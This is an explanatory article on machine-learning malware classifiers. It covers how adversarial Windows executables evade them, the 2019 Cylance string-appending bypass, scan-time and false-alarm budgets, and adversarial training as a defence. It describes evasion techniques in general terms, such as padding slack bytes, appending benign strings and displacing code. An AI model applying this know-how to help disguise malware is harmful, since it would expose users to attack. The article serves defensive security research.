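# Defending malware classifiers against evasion within a real-time budget

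## How malware classifiers work and how they are evaded

A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that decides whether a file is malicious. Antivirus products use classifiers alongside signatures, which are hand-written rules that match known malicious files. A signature is quick to check but usually covers only a small family of malware. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of new malicious samples at millions a day. A classifier learns from past examples of malicious and harmless files, so it can flag a file no analyst has seen.

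Attackers evade a classifier by altering a malicious file so that it is labeled clean but still does harm. Researchers call the altered file an adversarial example. Most published work concerns Windows programs, where it is also called an adversarial EXEmple.

### From file to verdict

Windows stores programs in the Portable Executable (PE) format, described in *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020). A PE file begins with a DOS header and a tiny DOS program, both kept only for compatibility with older Microsoft systems. The PE header comes next and gives facts such as the type of processor the program needs. It is followed by the "optional" header, which is required for programs and tells Windows how to load the file into memory. A section table then lists the file's sections, which come after it. One section usually holds the compiled code, and others hold constants,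 icons and other data. Any bytes after the last section form the overlay, which Windows ignores when loading the program.

Static analysis means judging a program from its file without running it. Demetrio and colleagues describe this process with two functions. A feature-extraction function φ turns the program z into a list of numbers, x = φ(z), and a prediction function f turns that list into a score. The detector raises an alarm if f(x) ≥ θ, where θ is the threshold. Evasion then means finding a program that behaves like z but scores below θ.

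The usual choice for φ is the EMBER feature set, which Anderson and Roth (2018) released with data on 1.1 million files. *EMBER* gives one program's features as an example. The program takes up 33,334 bytes on disk and 45,056 in memory. It imports 41 functions from libraries, exports none and has no digital signature. Its code section is 3,584 bytes long and has an entropy of about 6.4 bits per byte. (Entropy measures how unpredictable the bytes are. The maximum is 8, and compressed or encrypted content comes close to it.) The file contains 170 printable strings, averaging about eight characters, and none is a web address.

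EMBER sorts such facts into eight groups. Five require software that can parse the PE format: general file information, header fields, imports, exports and section properties. The other three treat the file as plain bytes and record the frequency of each byte value, the joint frequency of byte values and local entropy, and statistics on strings. Lists of names vary in length from file to file, so EMBER hashes them. Each imported function, for instance, falls into one of 1,024 numbered bins, and the model receives the bins. The 2018 version produced 2,351 numbers for every file, whatever its size. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version 3, which produces 2,568, including details of the digital signature and 88 features for parsing errors and warnings.

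Anderson and Roth used these numbers to train gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the code section's entropy is above 7, and ends in a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier trees combined. The model adds up the trees' outputs and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Their model had 100 trees with at most 31 end points each.

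With the threshold set at 0.871, a program scoring 0.90 would be blocked and one scoring 0.80 would be allowed to run. At that setting, the detector flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless test files and about 93% of the malicious ones. A lower threshold raised detection above 98.2% but increased the false positive rate to just under 1%. Because a model's detection rate changes with the threshold, it is hard to interpret without the corresponding false positive rate.

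### Raw bytes and running programs

Feature extraction takes expert knowledge, and malware often breaks the rules of the file format, which makes it hard to parse. To avoid both problems, Raff and colleagues built MalConv, a neural network that reads up to about two million raw bytes. Its first layer replaces each byte value with eight learned numbers, because byte 65 is not meaningfully closer to byte 66 than to byte 200. Then 128 filters, each a small pattern detector, pass over the file in windows of 500 bytes. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, a step called global max-pooling, and a final layer uses the 128 results to classify the file as malicious or benign.

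Max-pooling suits the PE format, in which the parts of a program can sit in almost any order, but it also creates a weakness. Demetrio and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that added content can affect MalConv's output almost regardless of where it is placed, as long as the filters respond to it more strongly than to the original program.

Anderson and Roth found that MalConv performed slightly worse than the trees on the EMBER test files, detecting 92.2% of malware at a 0.1% false positive rate and 97.3% at 1%. MalConv took ten days to train on two graphics processors, while the trees took three hours on a laptop, after 20 hours of feature extraction. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces the development of raw-byte networks from MalConv to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

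Dynamic analysis judges a program by its behaviour while it runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) or an emulator. It can reveal what the file alone does not show, such as code that the program unpacks in memory or downloads later. But it is slow. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) put signature matching at hundredths of a second per file, a static model at fractions of a second, and dynamic analysis often at several seconds. Sandboxes also impose time limits, and some malware detects the sandbox and delays its harmful behaviour. Dynamic models often do worse than static ones when used alone, though they are still useful as a last check. A user who is waiting for a file to open will therefore depend mostly on static analysis. Most of the evidence on evasion is also about static models, partly because there appear to be no stable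 public tools for attacking dynamic ones (Ponte and colleagues know of none).

### Counting detections, misses and false alarms

The table below gives invented results for one detector with a fixed threshold.

| Files tested | Number | Flagged | Passed as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Malicious, unaltered | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| The same malicious files, altered for evasion | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
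| Malicious files from two years later, unaltered | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

The 950 malicious files that the detector flags are true positives, and the 100 harmless files it flags are false positives. Its recall, also called the detection rate or true positive rate, is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Its false positive rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Together these figures state its clean accuracy: 95% detection at 1% false positives. (Many detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%, as Joyce and colleagues note.)

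Adversarial recall is the share of malicious files that the detector still catches after alteration, here 60%. The attack success rate is the remaining 40%. This slightly overstates the attack's effect, because the detector had missed 50 of these files before they were altered.

The last row shows concept drift. A model trained on older files becomes less accurate as developers change their tools and libraries and malware authors change their programs on purpose. The effect can be small over a few weeks. Joyce and colleagues' trees still detected 94.48% of malware at 1% false positives on files that appeared one to twelve weeks after the training period. The effect is large over years. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on programs dated 2019 to 2022. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms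 that are correct and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.78 for the EMBER trees and from 0.99 to 0.52 for MalConv. The dates are approximate because the programs' timestamps can be forged.

### Why evasion is possible

Much of a PE file can change without affecting what the program does. Modern Windows needs only two small fields of the DOS header. Sections must start at multiples of a set number of bytes, which leaves unused "slack" bytes between them, and the format allows extra sections and an overlay with any content. Changes in these places can help an attacker only because models take them into account.

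Neural malware classifiers give some weight to slack bytes, the empty space in a file. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) reported that MalConv focused on the wrong parts of the file. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) measured how much, using integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among the input bytes by following how the output changes between an empty file and the real one. For harmless files, MalConv gave 54% of the total weight to the code section and 26% to slack bytes. BBDNN, a deeper network that reads only the first 100 KB, gave 48% to the code and 41% to slack. For malicious files, MalConv gave slack 9% and BBDNN gave it 11%. The sample was small, at 420 files, but the pattern suggests that both networks have learned to associate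 certain kinds of empty space with harmless software.

Models built on features also learn shortcuts, and theirs are harder to find because each feature summarises many bytes. Demetrio's lecture slides, *Pick Two*, give digital certificates as an example. Certificates are more common in legitimate software, so the presence of one can alone lead the model to classify malware as legitimate.

### Changing numbers and changing programs

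*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) distinguishes feature-space attacks from problem-space attacks. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to the feature list x, within some limits, that makes the model misclassify x + δ. A problem-space attack has to produce a real program, which is harder because φ, the mapping from programs to feature lists, cannot be inverted. Many programs can share one feature list, and some feature lists match no program.

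Features also move together. On paper one can raise the number of imports and leave everything else as it was. In a real file the extra import takes up space, shifts the byte counts and may change a section's size and entropy. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features. They also set out four constraints on a real attack:

- the attacker must have suitable changes available;
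- the program must keep its behaviour;
- it must look plausible to a person who inspects it;
- the changes must survive preprocessing, such as the removal of dead code.

A test in feature space may therefore count attacks that nobody could build and miss real ones that change many features by more than the test allows. The constraints still do not make real attacks rare. Working with 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded both a well-known classifier and its hardened version, taking only minutes per app on average.

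### What the attacker knows and can spend

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be scores or only verdicts, and typically submits many variants of a file to find one that passes. Real attackers can fall between the two. Ponte and colleagues point out in their study of compound systems that vendors often install signatures and static models on users' own machines, where an attacker can extract them, while dynamic analysis may run in the cloud, where the attacker can't access it.

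In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares a file against another model and only then tries it on the target. Success rates vary widely. *REPLICANT* (2026), which trains an attacker by machine learning, reports 41.4% success for transferred files even when the two models differed in training period, design and features. Success rose to 73.0% when the trained attacker could also query the target. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) cites an attack tool that succeeded 53.84% of the time against an EMBER classifier but only 2.31% on average against commercial antivirus products.

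An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. For example, the attacker may know that a detector splits files into pieces and takes a vote, without having its parameters. Defences that look strong against transferred files can fail against adaptive attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which includes a test on Gmail, proposes a preprocessing step with a secret key. The step greatly reduced transfer, but according to the paper, an attacker who has full access or can search extensively could still evade detection.

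That budget is the limit a test places on the attacker, usually a number of changed bytes, a number of queries or both. In image recognition, a small budget means a change that a person should not notice. This standard doesn't suit programs, because hardly anyone looks at their bytes. The Gmail study notes that byte counts do not fully capture an attacker's effort, because a motivated attacker could change more bytes. A byte budget is best treated as a scale for comparing detectors, and *EXE-Bench* uses budgets ranging from small edits to megabytes of added content.

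### The Cylance bypass of 2019

The best-known public case involved CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied heavily on a neural network. On July 18, 2019, two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that they could make it accept most malware by adding text to the files, without changing what the programs did. They had studied the product's feature extraction and found that it depended heavily on strings and favoured those from one video game. The project took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

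The bypass's success rate is disputed. The researchers reported success with all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability note from a US coordination centre, gives about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. Even at 50%, an unskilled attacker would need only a couple of files to find one that worked.

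Cylance had a fix within three days. The fix added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company called the problem fully remediated, but CERT/CC expected that attackers could still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features. It saw no easy solution to this weakness, which is common to machine-learning models, and advised using other kinds of detection as well. CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an official US alert, referred administrators to that advice.

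### Current detectors

High accuracy on unaltered files is a poor predictor of resistance to evasion. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte et al.) attacked detectors with up to 500 queries per file and measured detection as the number of changed bytes grew. A robustness score of 1 would mean that a detector caught every altered file, however many bytes were changed. The EMBER trees scored 0.80 and MalConv 0.18, although both had an F1 score of 0.99 on unaltered files. A network that treats programs as images scored 0.01. BBDNN scored 0.79, but it reads only 100 KB of each file, and its score may be high because much of the added content fell outside that window.

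Newer designs are also vulnerable. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) tested several detectors on 111 malicious files. When harmless padding made up a quarter of the input, one detector's recall fell from 88.29% to 50.45%, and the most robust detector's fell from 90.99% to 63.06%.

The score of 0.80 for the EMBER trees seems hard to reconcile with the results of Košťál and Jureček, whose altered files evaded an EMBER classifier at rates of 98.35% and 92.20% in two collections. Much of the difference probably comes from how they built the collections. They ran five attack tools, some of them aimed at that very classifier, kept the best result for each file and left out files on which every tool failed. The classifier also detected only 42.1% and 73.4% of the files before they were altered. Their figures show what a persistent attacker with several tools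 can achieve, whereas *EXE-Bench* averages over a few standard attacks of different sizes. Neither gives the probability that the next malicious file will evade detection.

Joyce and colleagues studied evasion outside the laboratory by collecting 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged at first. They mixed these with harmless files and tested their own tree-based classifier, which scored 0.57 for area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect detector scores 1. The classifier did much better on malware from families absent from the training data, scoring 0.90, even though that test contained fewer than half as many malicious files, which tends to lower the score.

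## Setting the limits on scan time and false alarms

Most defences against evasion slow the scan, raise more false alarms, or both, so anyone choosing one needs to know how much delay and how many false alarms are acceptable. The time available depends mainly on where the scan takes place and who is waiting for the verdict. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how many harmless files the detector scans and what happens to the files it flags.

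### Where scanning happens

| Place | Who waits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| File opening on a laptop | The user, looking at the screen | A few processor cores, shared with the user's other programs |
| Mail gateway | The recipient, who often doesn't know a message is coming | Servers that handle mail for a whole organisation |
| Cloud service | Often a user whose laptop has asked for a second opinion | Large servers, graphics processors and sandboxes |
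| Overnight batch | Nobody until morning | Whatever machines are idle |

A one-minute delay would hardly matter at a mail gateway, but the same delay on every file would make a laptop unusable. An overnight scan can take far longer, but it examines files already stored, some of which may have run during the day.

The limits are tightest on the laptop. *Performance Test April 2026* (2026), from the independent testing lab AV-Comparatives, represents a low-end PC with a machine that has an Intel Core i3 processor, 8 GB of memory and a solid-state drive. A defence that needs a graphics processor will not run well on such a machine.

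Vendors keep scans fast by splitting the work between the user's computer and the cloud. In about 2018, Microsoft described a system that ran small models on the user's computer. One that detected an outbreak of the Emotet trojan combined only 20 decision trees. When a local model found a file likely to be malicious, the computer sent the cloud a description of it, including its size, entropy, partial hashes and behaviour under emulation. About 30 larger models, some using millions of features, then judged the description in parallel. The service combined their outputs with reputation data and lists of known harmless files, and replied in a fraction of a second.

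Cloud models are also harder to evade, because attackers can't test them without sending queries that the vendor can see and react to. But cloud scanning depends on the network, which adds delay.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time from submitting a file to receiving a verdict, including reading the file and extracting its features. It varies from file to file, so an average can mislead. Suppose a detector takes 0.05 seconds on 980 files out of 1,000 and 6 seconds on the other 20, perhaps because they are large. The average is only 0.17 seconds, but a user who opens 50 new files a day will wait six seconds about once a day. P99 latency, the time within which 99% of files receive a verdict, is 6 seconds here, so it reveals these delays.

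Throughput is the number of files a system processes per second. Systems often raise it by working in batches, since a graphics processor can apply a model to many files at once, but this doesn't shorten the wait for any one file. A server that needs 2 seconds for a batch of 1,000 files has a throughput of 500 files per second, or an average of 2 milliseconds per file, but every file in the batch waits at least 2 seconds for its verdict. If files arrive at 100 per second, the first one waits about 10 seconds for the batch to fill and then 2 more for its result. A smaller batch would shorten the wait but use the hardware less efficiently.

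Rhode, Burnap and Wedgbury (2021) measured a similar gap in *Real-Time Malware Process Detection and Automated Process Killing*. Their software monitors processes (running programs) and stops those it classifies as malicious. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, took about 9 milliseconds to classify a batch of 100 processes, or 0.09 milliseconds each. In live use, a full round of collecting data, classifying and stopping processes took just under 0.3 seconds on average and 0.81 seconds at worst. Collecting data was a bigger constraint than running the model, so a defence that adds little to the model's running time may still be too slow if it requires more data.

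### Documented time limits

Some published time limits are technical requirements. Others are product settings, compliance rules or contest rules, and a designer has more freedom with these.

The strictest limits apply when a computer starts. Windows can load an early-launch antimalware driver, which checks other drivers as the system boots. Microsoft's *ELAM Logo Test* requires the driver to return each verification call within 0.5 milliseconds, and a single slower call fails the test. The driver and its data must also fit in 128 KB of memory, which rules out most of the models discussed so far. MalConv's 128 filters each cover 500 bytes, with eight numbers per byte, so they hold at least 512,000 weights. At four bytes per weight, they need about 2 MB, or 16 times the limit.

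For ordinary files, the best-documented time limit is the one in Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which can stop a suspicious file from running while it queries the cloud. According to Microsoft's current documentation, the hold lasts 10 seconds by default, and an administrator can add 1 to 50 seconds, for a maximum of 60. These settings show how long Microsoft is willing to make a user wait for a doubtful file, and they do not apply to every file. Microsoft's help page *What is a cloud security scan?* explains that the extra scan covers unfamiliar apps, programs, scripts and macros from the internet.

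Some organisations have less choice. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must enable extended cloud check* (2026) reproduces a rule from a US Defense Department security guide, which requires the full 50-second extension. An auditor must report any other value as a finding of medium severity. This is a compliance rule, and it reflects a judgement that protection is worth a longer wait. (The five seconds per file allowed in Microsoft's evasion competition were a contest rule.)

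None of these figures gives a safe latency for the first, local scan. That scan runs on every file, while a ten-second hold is tolerable because it is rare.

### When time runs out

When no verdict arrives in time, a system that fails open lets the file run, while one that fails closed keeps it blocked. Defender's cloud check fails open, because Defender allows the file to run when the waiting period ends.

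In a case Microsoft published in July 2017, Defender took less than ten seconds to identify and quarantine a new variant of the Spora ransomware. A user had downloaded the file, which was disguised as a font update. The local scan flagged it as suspicious but didn't identify it as malware. The cloud service made a first assessment in 312 milliseconds and requested the whole file, which took about two seconds to upload. Five seconds after the upload, a classifier had put the probability of malware above 95% and the service had sent back a signature. Defender quarantined the file one second later.

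The whole sequence took eight seconds. If the ten-second clock started with the first query, two seconds remained, and a slower connection could easily have used them up. A defence that added three seconds to the cloud analysis would have let the ransomware run, even if it had made the classifier more accurate.

Detection figures should include timeouts. Suppose a detector has 95% recall when it finishes, but fails to finish in time on 3% of malicious files. If the system lets those files through, its actual recall is about 92%. An attacker who can slow scans down can also use the timeout to evade detection.

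Failing closed removes that opening but causes false alarms when harmless files time out. A detector whose P99 latency exactly equals the time limit will time out on about 1% of files. If nearly all files are harmless, failing closed will block about 1% of them, regardless of how the classifier would have scored them. A service that can tolerate blocking only 0.1% must scan 99.9% of files on time, so keeping P99 latency within the limit is not enough. Failing closed makes most sense at a mail gateway, where a message can stay in quarantine until the scan finishes.

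A strict limit on false alarms can let malware run even when a classifier identifies it quickly. In October 2017 a user in St Petersburg downloaded the new Bad Rabbit ransomware, and Defender sent it to its cloud service. Microsoft reported that a neural network correctly classified the file as malware within seconds, but with a probability of only 81.6%. The service required at least 90% to avoid false positives, so it allowed the file to run. It then ran a copy in a sandbox, and a classifier that used both static and dynamic features gave a probability of 90.7%. Defender blocked the next copy it encountered, 14 minutes after the first, by which time there were nine victims.

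The false-alarm limit determined the outcome in this case. A one-minute hold would have helped only if the sandbox had finished within that minute, whereas a threshold of 80% would have stopped the first copy. Microsoft said organisations willing to accept more false positives could choose a more aggressive setting, but that setting would also have applied to every harmless program with a similar score.

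### How much antivirus products slow a computer

Users notice when an antivirus product slows the whole computer, and independent labs measure this by timing everyday tasks with and without the product. AV-TEST's *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026) gives industry averages from a test of 16 home products on Windows 11 in May and June 2026.

| Task | Average slowdown, standard PC | Average slowdown, high-end PC |
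|---|---|---|
| Opening popular websites | 14% | 12% |
| Downloading common programs | 0% | 0% |
| Launching programs | 12% | 5% |
| Installing programs | 30% | 22% |
| Copying files | 4% | 4% |

Installation probably slows down most because it creates many files that the product has not scanned before. Products can skip files they have already scanned, which reduces the delay in repeated tasks such as launching the same program. If a defence makes each scan slower, users will therefore notice it mainly when they install or update software.

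Individual products also differ widely from the averages. The product that AV-TEST's report certifies slowed installation by only 6% on the standard PC. On AV-Comparatives' low-end machine, impact scores ranged from 3.3 for McAfee to 33.4 for Sophos, with Microsoft at 12.9. The impact score is the number of points by which a product falls short of 190, which combines a maximum of 90 for speed in everyday tasks with an office-work baseline of 100 for a computer without security software.

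Neither lab reports the time per file or separates the classifier from the rest of the product, so their figures don't directly give a latency limit, but they can show how a slower classifier would affect users. An installation that takes 60 seconds on an unprotected computer takes 78 seconds at the average slowdown of 30%. If the classifier accounts for 6 of the 18 extra seconds, a defence that makes it ten times slower would turn those 6 seconds into 60, and the installation would take 132 seconds. Users would notice the delay, and some would turn the product off.

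### Delay in detectors that watch running programs

A detector that monitors running programs lets a program start at once and classifies it by what it does, so the user doesn't have to wait to open a file. The longer the detector takes to stop a malicious program, the more damage the program can do.

Rhode and colleagues measured this damage with ransomware because encrypted files are easy to count. They ran 22 fast-acting samples for 30 seconds each, first without protection and then with four models that could kill processes automatically. They estimated the models' false positive rates on a separate set of test programs.

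| Model | Files damaged | Damage prevented | Harmless processes wrongly killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19,997 | – | – |
| Decision tree | 3 | 99.98% | 34% |
| Random forest | 1,464 | 92.68% | 18% |
| Boosted trees, four alerts required | 15,432 | 22.83% | 5% |
| AdaBoost regression | 20,578 | 0% | 2% |

(The last model appears to have made things worse only because ransomware behaves slightly differently each time it runs. The paper's abstract gives 14% false positives for the system, but its detailed results for the random forest imply 18%.)

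The decision tree almost eliminated the damage, but it killed a third of harmless processes, which would make a computer useless. The two models with the fewest false positives missed most of the ransomware. Rhode and colleagues preferred the random forest as a compromise, but concluded that its false positive rate was still too high for real use. They also had to write an exception for the software running their experiment, because the models kept killing it.

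Setting these limits is hard partly because the detector judges each process repeatedly, so false alarms accumulate. In one test, a neural network wrongly flagged about 20% of the measurements of harmless processes. When a single alert was enough to kill a process, it killed about 40% of the harmless ones. Waiting for a second alert lowered a random forest's false positive rate from 33% to 18%, but lowered its detection rate from 93% to 88%. Waiting also gives ransomware more time to encrypt files.

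Even a very low false positive rate per check can make a false alarm likely over many checks. A detector that checked a process once a second, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in an hour if the checks were independent. Real checks are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a behavioural detector's false positive rate is of little use unless it is measured over the whole life of a process.

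Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, found a similar trade-off with a detector that monitors disk activity and halts all writing after repeated signs of ransomware. They tested it on ten ransomware families absent from its training data. When each decision used only 2 disk actions, accuracy was 76% and the ransomware affected 32 files on average before the halt. With 20 actions, accuracy was 82% and 56 files were affected. With 100 actions, accuracy was 95% but 114 files were affected. On harmless programs the detector had not seen before, the false positive rate was at most 3.6%. This is much lower than the random forest's 18%, though the two tests used different programs and units.

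Raz and colleagues cite a report that the ransomware LockBit can encrypt up to 20,000 files a minute, or about 333 a second. Once under way at that speed, it would encrypt 100 files during a monitoring round of 0.3 seconds and 270 during one of 0.81 seconds.

Designers can train a model to decide sooner. *Towards Low-Latency and Adaptive Ransomware Detection Using Contrastive Learning* (Pan, Shu and Alemayoh, 2025) adds a penalty for delay to the training loss. The penalty is t/T, where T is the length of a recorded run and t is the time at which the model's internal representations of ransomware and a harmless program become clearly different. A model that separates them halfway through the run therefore receives a penalty of 0.5. The paper reports responses up to six times faster than existing detectors, though part of the gain may come from collecting the data in hardware instead of software.

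### The false-alarm budget

A false positive rate of 1% can still produce many false alarms if a service scans many harmless files. Suppose a service scans 1,000,000 files a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious and 999,000 are harmless. At 90% recall, it detects 900 of the malicious files. The table shows how many false alarms it also raises.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Real detections per day | Share of alarms that are real |
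|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 900 | 90% |

In general, if π is the share of files that are malicious, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When malware is rare, the false positive rate f matters much more than recall r. At a 1% false positive rate, raising recall from 90% to 99% increases the share of alarms that are real only from 8% to 9%. Keeping recall at 90% and cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% increases that share to 47%. A defence that improves adversarial recall by several points but doubles the false positive rate may therefore leave the people who handle the alarms worse off. If each alarm takes an analyst five minutes, the 999 daily false alarms at a 0.1% rate take 83 hours of work, and the 9,990 at a 1% rate take more than 830.

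The share of files that are malicious depends on where the detector runs. If 1% of files at a mail gateway are malicious, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will be right about 48% of the time when it raises an alarm. That percentage will be much lower on a company's shared drives, where malicious files are much rarer. The harm from each false alarm varies as well. On a laptop, it may block a program someone needs for work, while in an overnight batch scan it may only add a line to a list.

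Finished products have far lower false positive rates than the classifiers in most research. In AV-TEST's test of May and June 2026, products wrongly flagged an average of 2 files out of 1,223,746, a rate of about 0.00016%. In the lab's previous round, 13 of 14 products flagged at most one or two of more than 1.5 million harmless applications, according to *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026).

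A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% is about 600 times worse than that average, but the average is for whole products, which also use reputation data and lists of known harmless files to prevent many false alarms. If such a list contained 99% of the 999,000 harmless files in the example, only 9,990 would reach the classifier, and a rate of 0.1% would produce about 10 false alarms a day. The real number would probably be higher, since unfamiliar files tend to be harder to classify. A company would also probably see a higher false alarm rate on its in-house software than the lab results show, because no vendor has that software on a list.

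### A sample budget

The following budget is for an invented company whose 5,000 laptops together open 1,000,000 new files a day. The figures are judgements, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

| Item | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the laptop | P99 latency of 0.5 seconds | The user waits for every new file |
| Verdict from the cloud, doubtful files only | 8 seconds for 99.9% of files | Leaves 2 seconds of a ten-second hold |
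| Memory on the laptop | 200 MB | About 2.5% of 8 GB |
| Classifier's false positive rate | 0.1% | 999 false alarms a day before any list of harmless files |
| False alarms that reach users | 100 a day | One per laptop every 50 days |
| Cloud throughput | 60 files per second | Five times the average rate if every file went there |
| Timeout | Let the file run, continue the analysis and quarantine it later if necessary | Blocking would interrupt work whenever the network was slow |

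Suppose the company's undefended classifier takes 0.05 seconds per file on a laptop, with 0.04 spent reading the file and extracting features and 0.01 running the model. A defence that extracts the features once and then runs the model repeatedly could run it 46 times within the laptop's half-second limit. A defence that alters the file before each run has to extract the features again every time, so it could manage only ten runs. A hundred such runs, one after another, would take 5 seconds, which is ten times the laptop's limit but would fit within the cloud's 8 seconds if uploading and everything else took less than 3.

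## Hardening a single model: adversarial training and robust features

Some defences leave scan time almost unchanged. They still run one model once per file, but change how the model learns or which features of the file it uses. The vendor does most of the extra work before releasing the model.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training adds altered malicious files, correctly labelled as malware, to the training data. Files that fooled an earlier version of the model may teach the current one little, so the training program keeps making new ones:

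1. Take a small batch of malicious and harmless files.
2. Attack the model in its current state by altering some of the files until it misjudges them.
3. Measure the model's error on both the altered and the unaltered files, using the true labels.
4. Adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce that error, then take the next batch.

Researchers write the goal as a min-max problem. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, f(x, θ) for its output on file x, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. P(x) is the set of files an attacker could make from x. Training looks for the θ that achieves

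min over θ of Σ [ λ · max over x′ in P(x) of L(f(x′, θ), y) + (1 − λ) · L(f(x, θ), y) ],

where the sum runs over the training files. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move, the altered version that the model gets most wrong. The outer minimum is the defender's reply. The weight λ, commonly 0.5, divides the effort between altered and unaltered files. If a file has a loss of 0.1 and its worst altered version a loss of 2.3, the file adds 1.2 to the total, nearly all of it from the altered version.

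Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, because P(x) contains too many programs to check. Training therefore relies on an attack tool that finds a bad case, though not necessarily the worst one. The model learns to resist the attacks that tool can find, with no guarantee against others.

A hardened MalConv takes as long to scan a file as an ordinary one because it has the same number of filters and weights. Only their values differ, so each file needs the same arithmetic. Decision trees also take as long as before if their number and size stay the same, although an update that adds trees makes the model slightly slower. Hardening should therefore leave scanning time about the same, and a published estimate of a tenfold increase needs some other explanation.

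### Training on working programs

Before 2023, researchers had used adversarial training on malware classifiers only with extracted features, because altering real programs took too long. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) calculated the computing time for MalConv. One attack took an average of 4,424 seconds per file, so altering the 220,000 files needed for one epoch (a single pass through the training data) would take about 31 years of computing.

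The researchers made adversarial training feasible by limiting each attack to ten rounds instead of 200, fixing slow code, and spreading the work over more than 140 workers on 13 servers. An epoch then took one to ten days.

The training set held about 223,000 Windows programs from 2020, half of them malicious. The team used three attacks that keep a program working. Displacement moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, replacement swaps instructions for equivalent ones, and appending adds bytes at the end of the file. In the test, each attack had full access to the model and up to 200 rounds to disguise 100 malicious files that the original model had detected with high confidence. The table gives attack success rates after one epoch, with every model's threshold set for 0.1% false positives. The displacement and replacement rows average several training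 settings.

| Trained against | Displacement | Replacement | Appending | Clean detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| Replacement | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Appending | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

The paper's best-known result, a fall in attack success from 90% to 5%, comes from the best setting for displacement alone, and even that may overstate the defence's effectiveness. The team's later paper lists success rates of 5%, 8% and 11% for its most robust displacement-trained model, depending on how much the attack could enlarge the file, so the 5% may apply only to the smallest enlargement. Appending still succeeded against that model up to 71% of the time, so an attacker's simplest response is to switch methods.

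Training against all three attacks closes most of that gap but lowers clean detection by about five points. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common the attacks are. Against displacement, it saves 76 of every 100 altered files and loses about 5 of every 100 unaltered ones, so it pays only if more than about 6% of malicious files arrive altered in this way. (This assumes that real attackers do as well as the test's attackers, who knew everything about the model.)

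Some versions of the training that needed less computation did poorly. Training with random displacement, rather than displacement aimed at the model's weaknesses, lowered the attack's success only to 78%. Stopping after 10,000 of the 55,000 batches gave most of the resistance but left clean detection at about 90%. More aggressive training could also make the model worse. When the training files included appended content of up to 5% of their size, clean detection fell to 17% and all three attacks succeeded 94% of the time.

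Some resistance carried over to changes absent from training. When a separate tool altered section names, added sections and broke checksums, the model trained on all three attacks detected 49% of files, compared with 23% for the original model.

### Training without working programs

A year later, the team stopped making working programs for training. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) used integrated gradients to find the stretches of a file that most influenced the model, then overwrote them with bytes chosen to mislead it. The altered file usually won't run, but training on it still teaches the network not to depend on a few short stretches. The method, GreedyBlock, alters only one file per batch and uses dropout, which hides random parts of the input and of the network during training.

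| | Trained on all three attacks | Best GreedyBlock model |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the most effective attack | 33% | 17% |
| Clean detection at 0.1% false positives | 91% | 96% |
| Computing time | About 173 days (estimated) | 258 hours |

The "hours" in the title amount to nearly 11 days for this model, though some others took little more than a day. The "months" are total computing time, which the earlier study split among many workers. GreedyBlock runs as a single process, so it reduces the hardware needed more than it reduces the waiting time.

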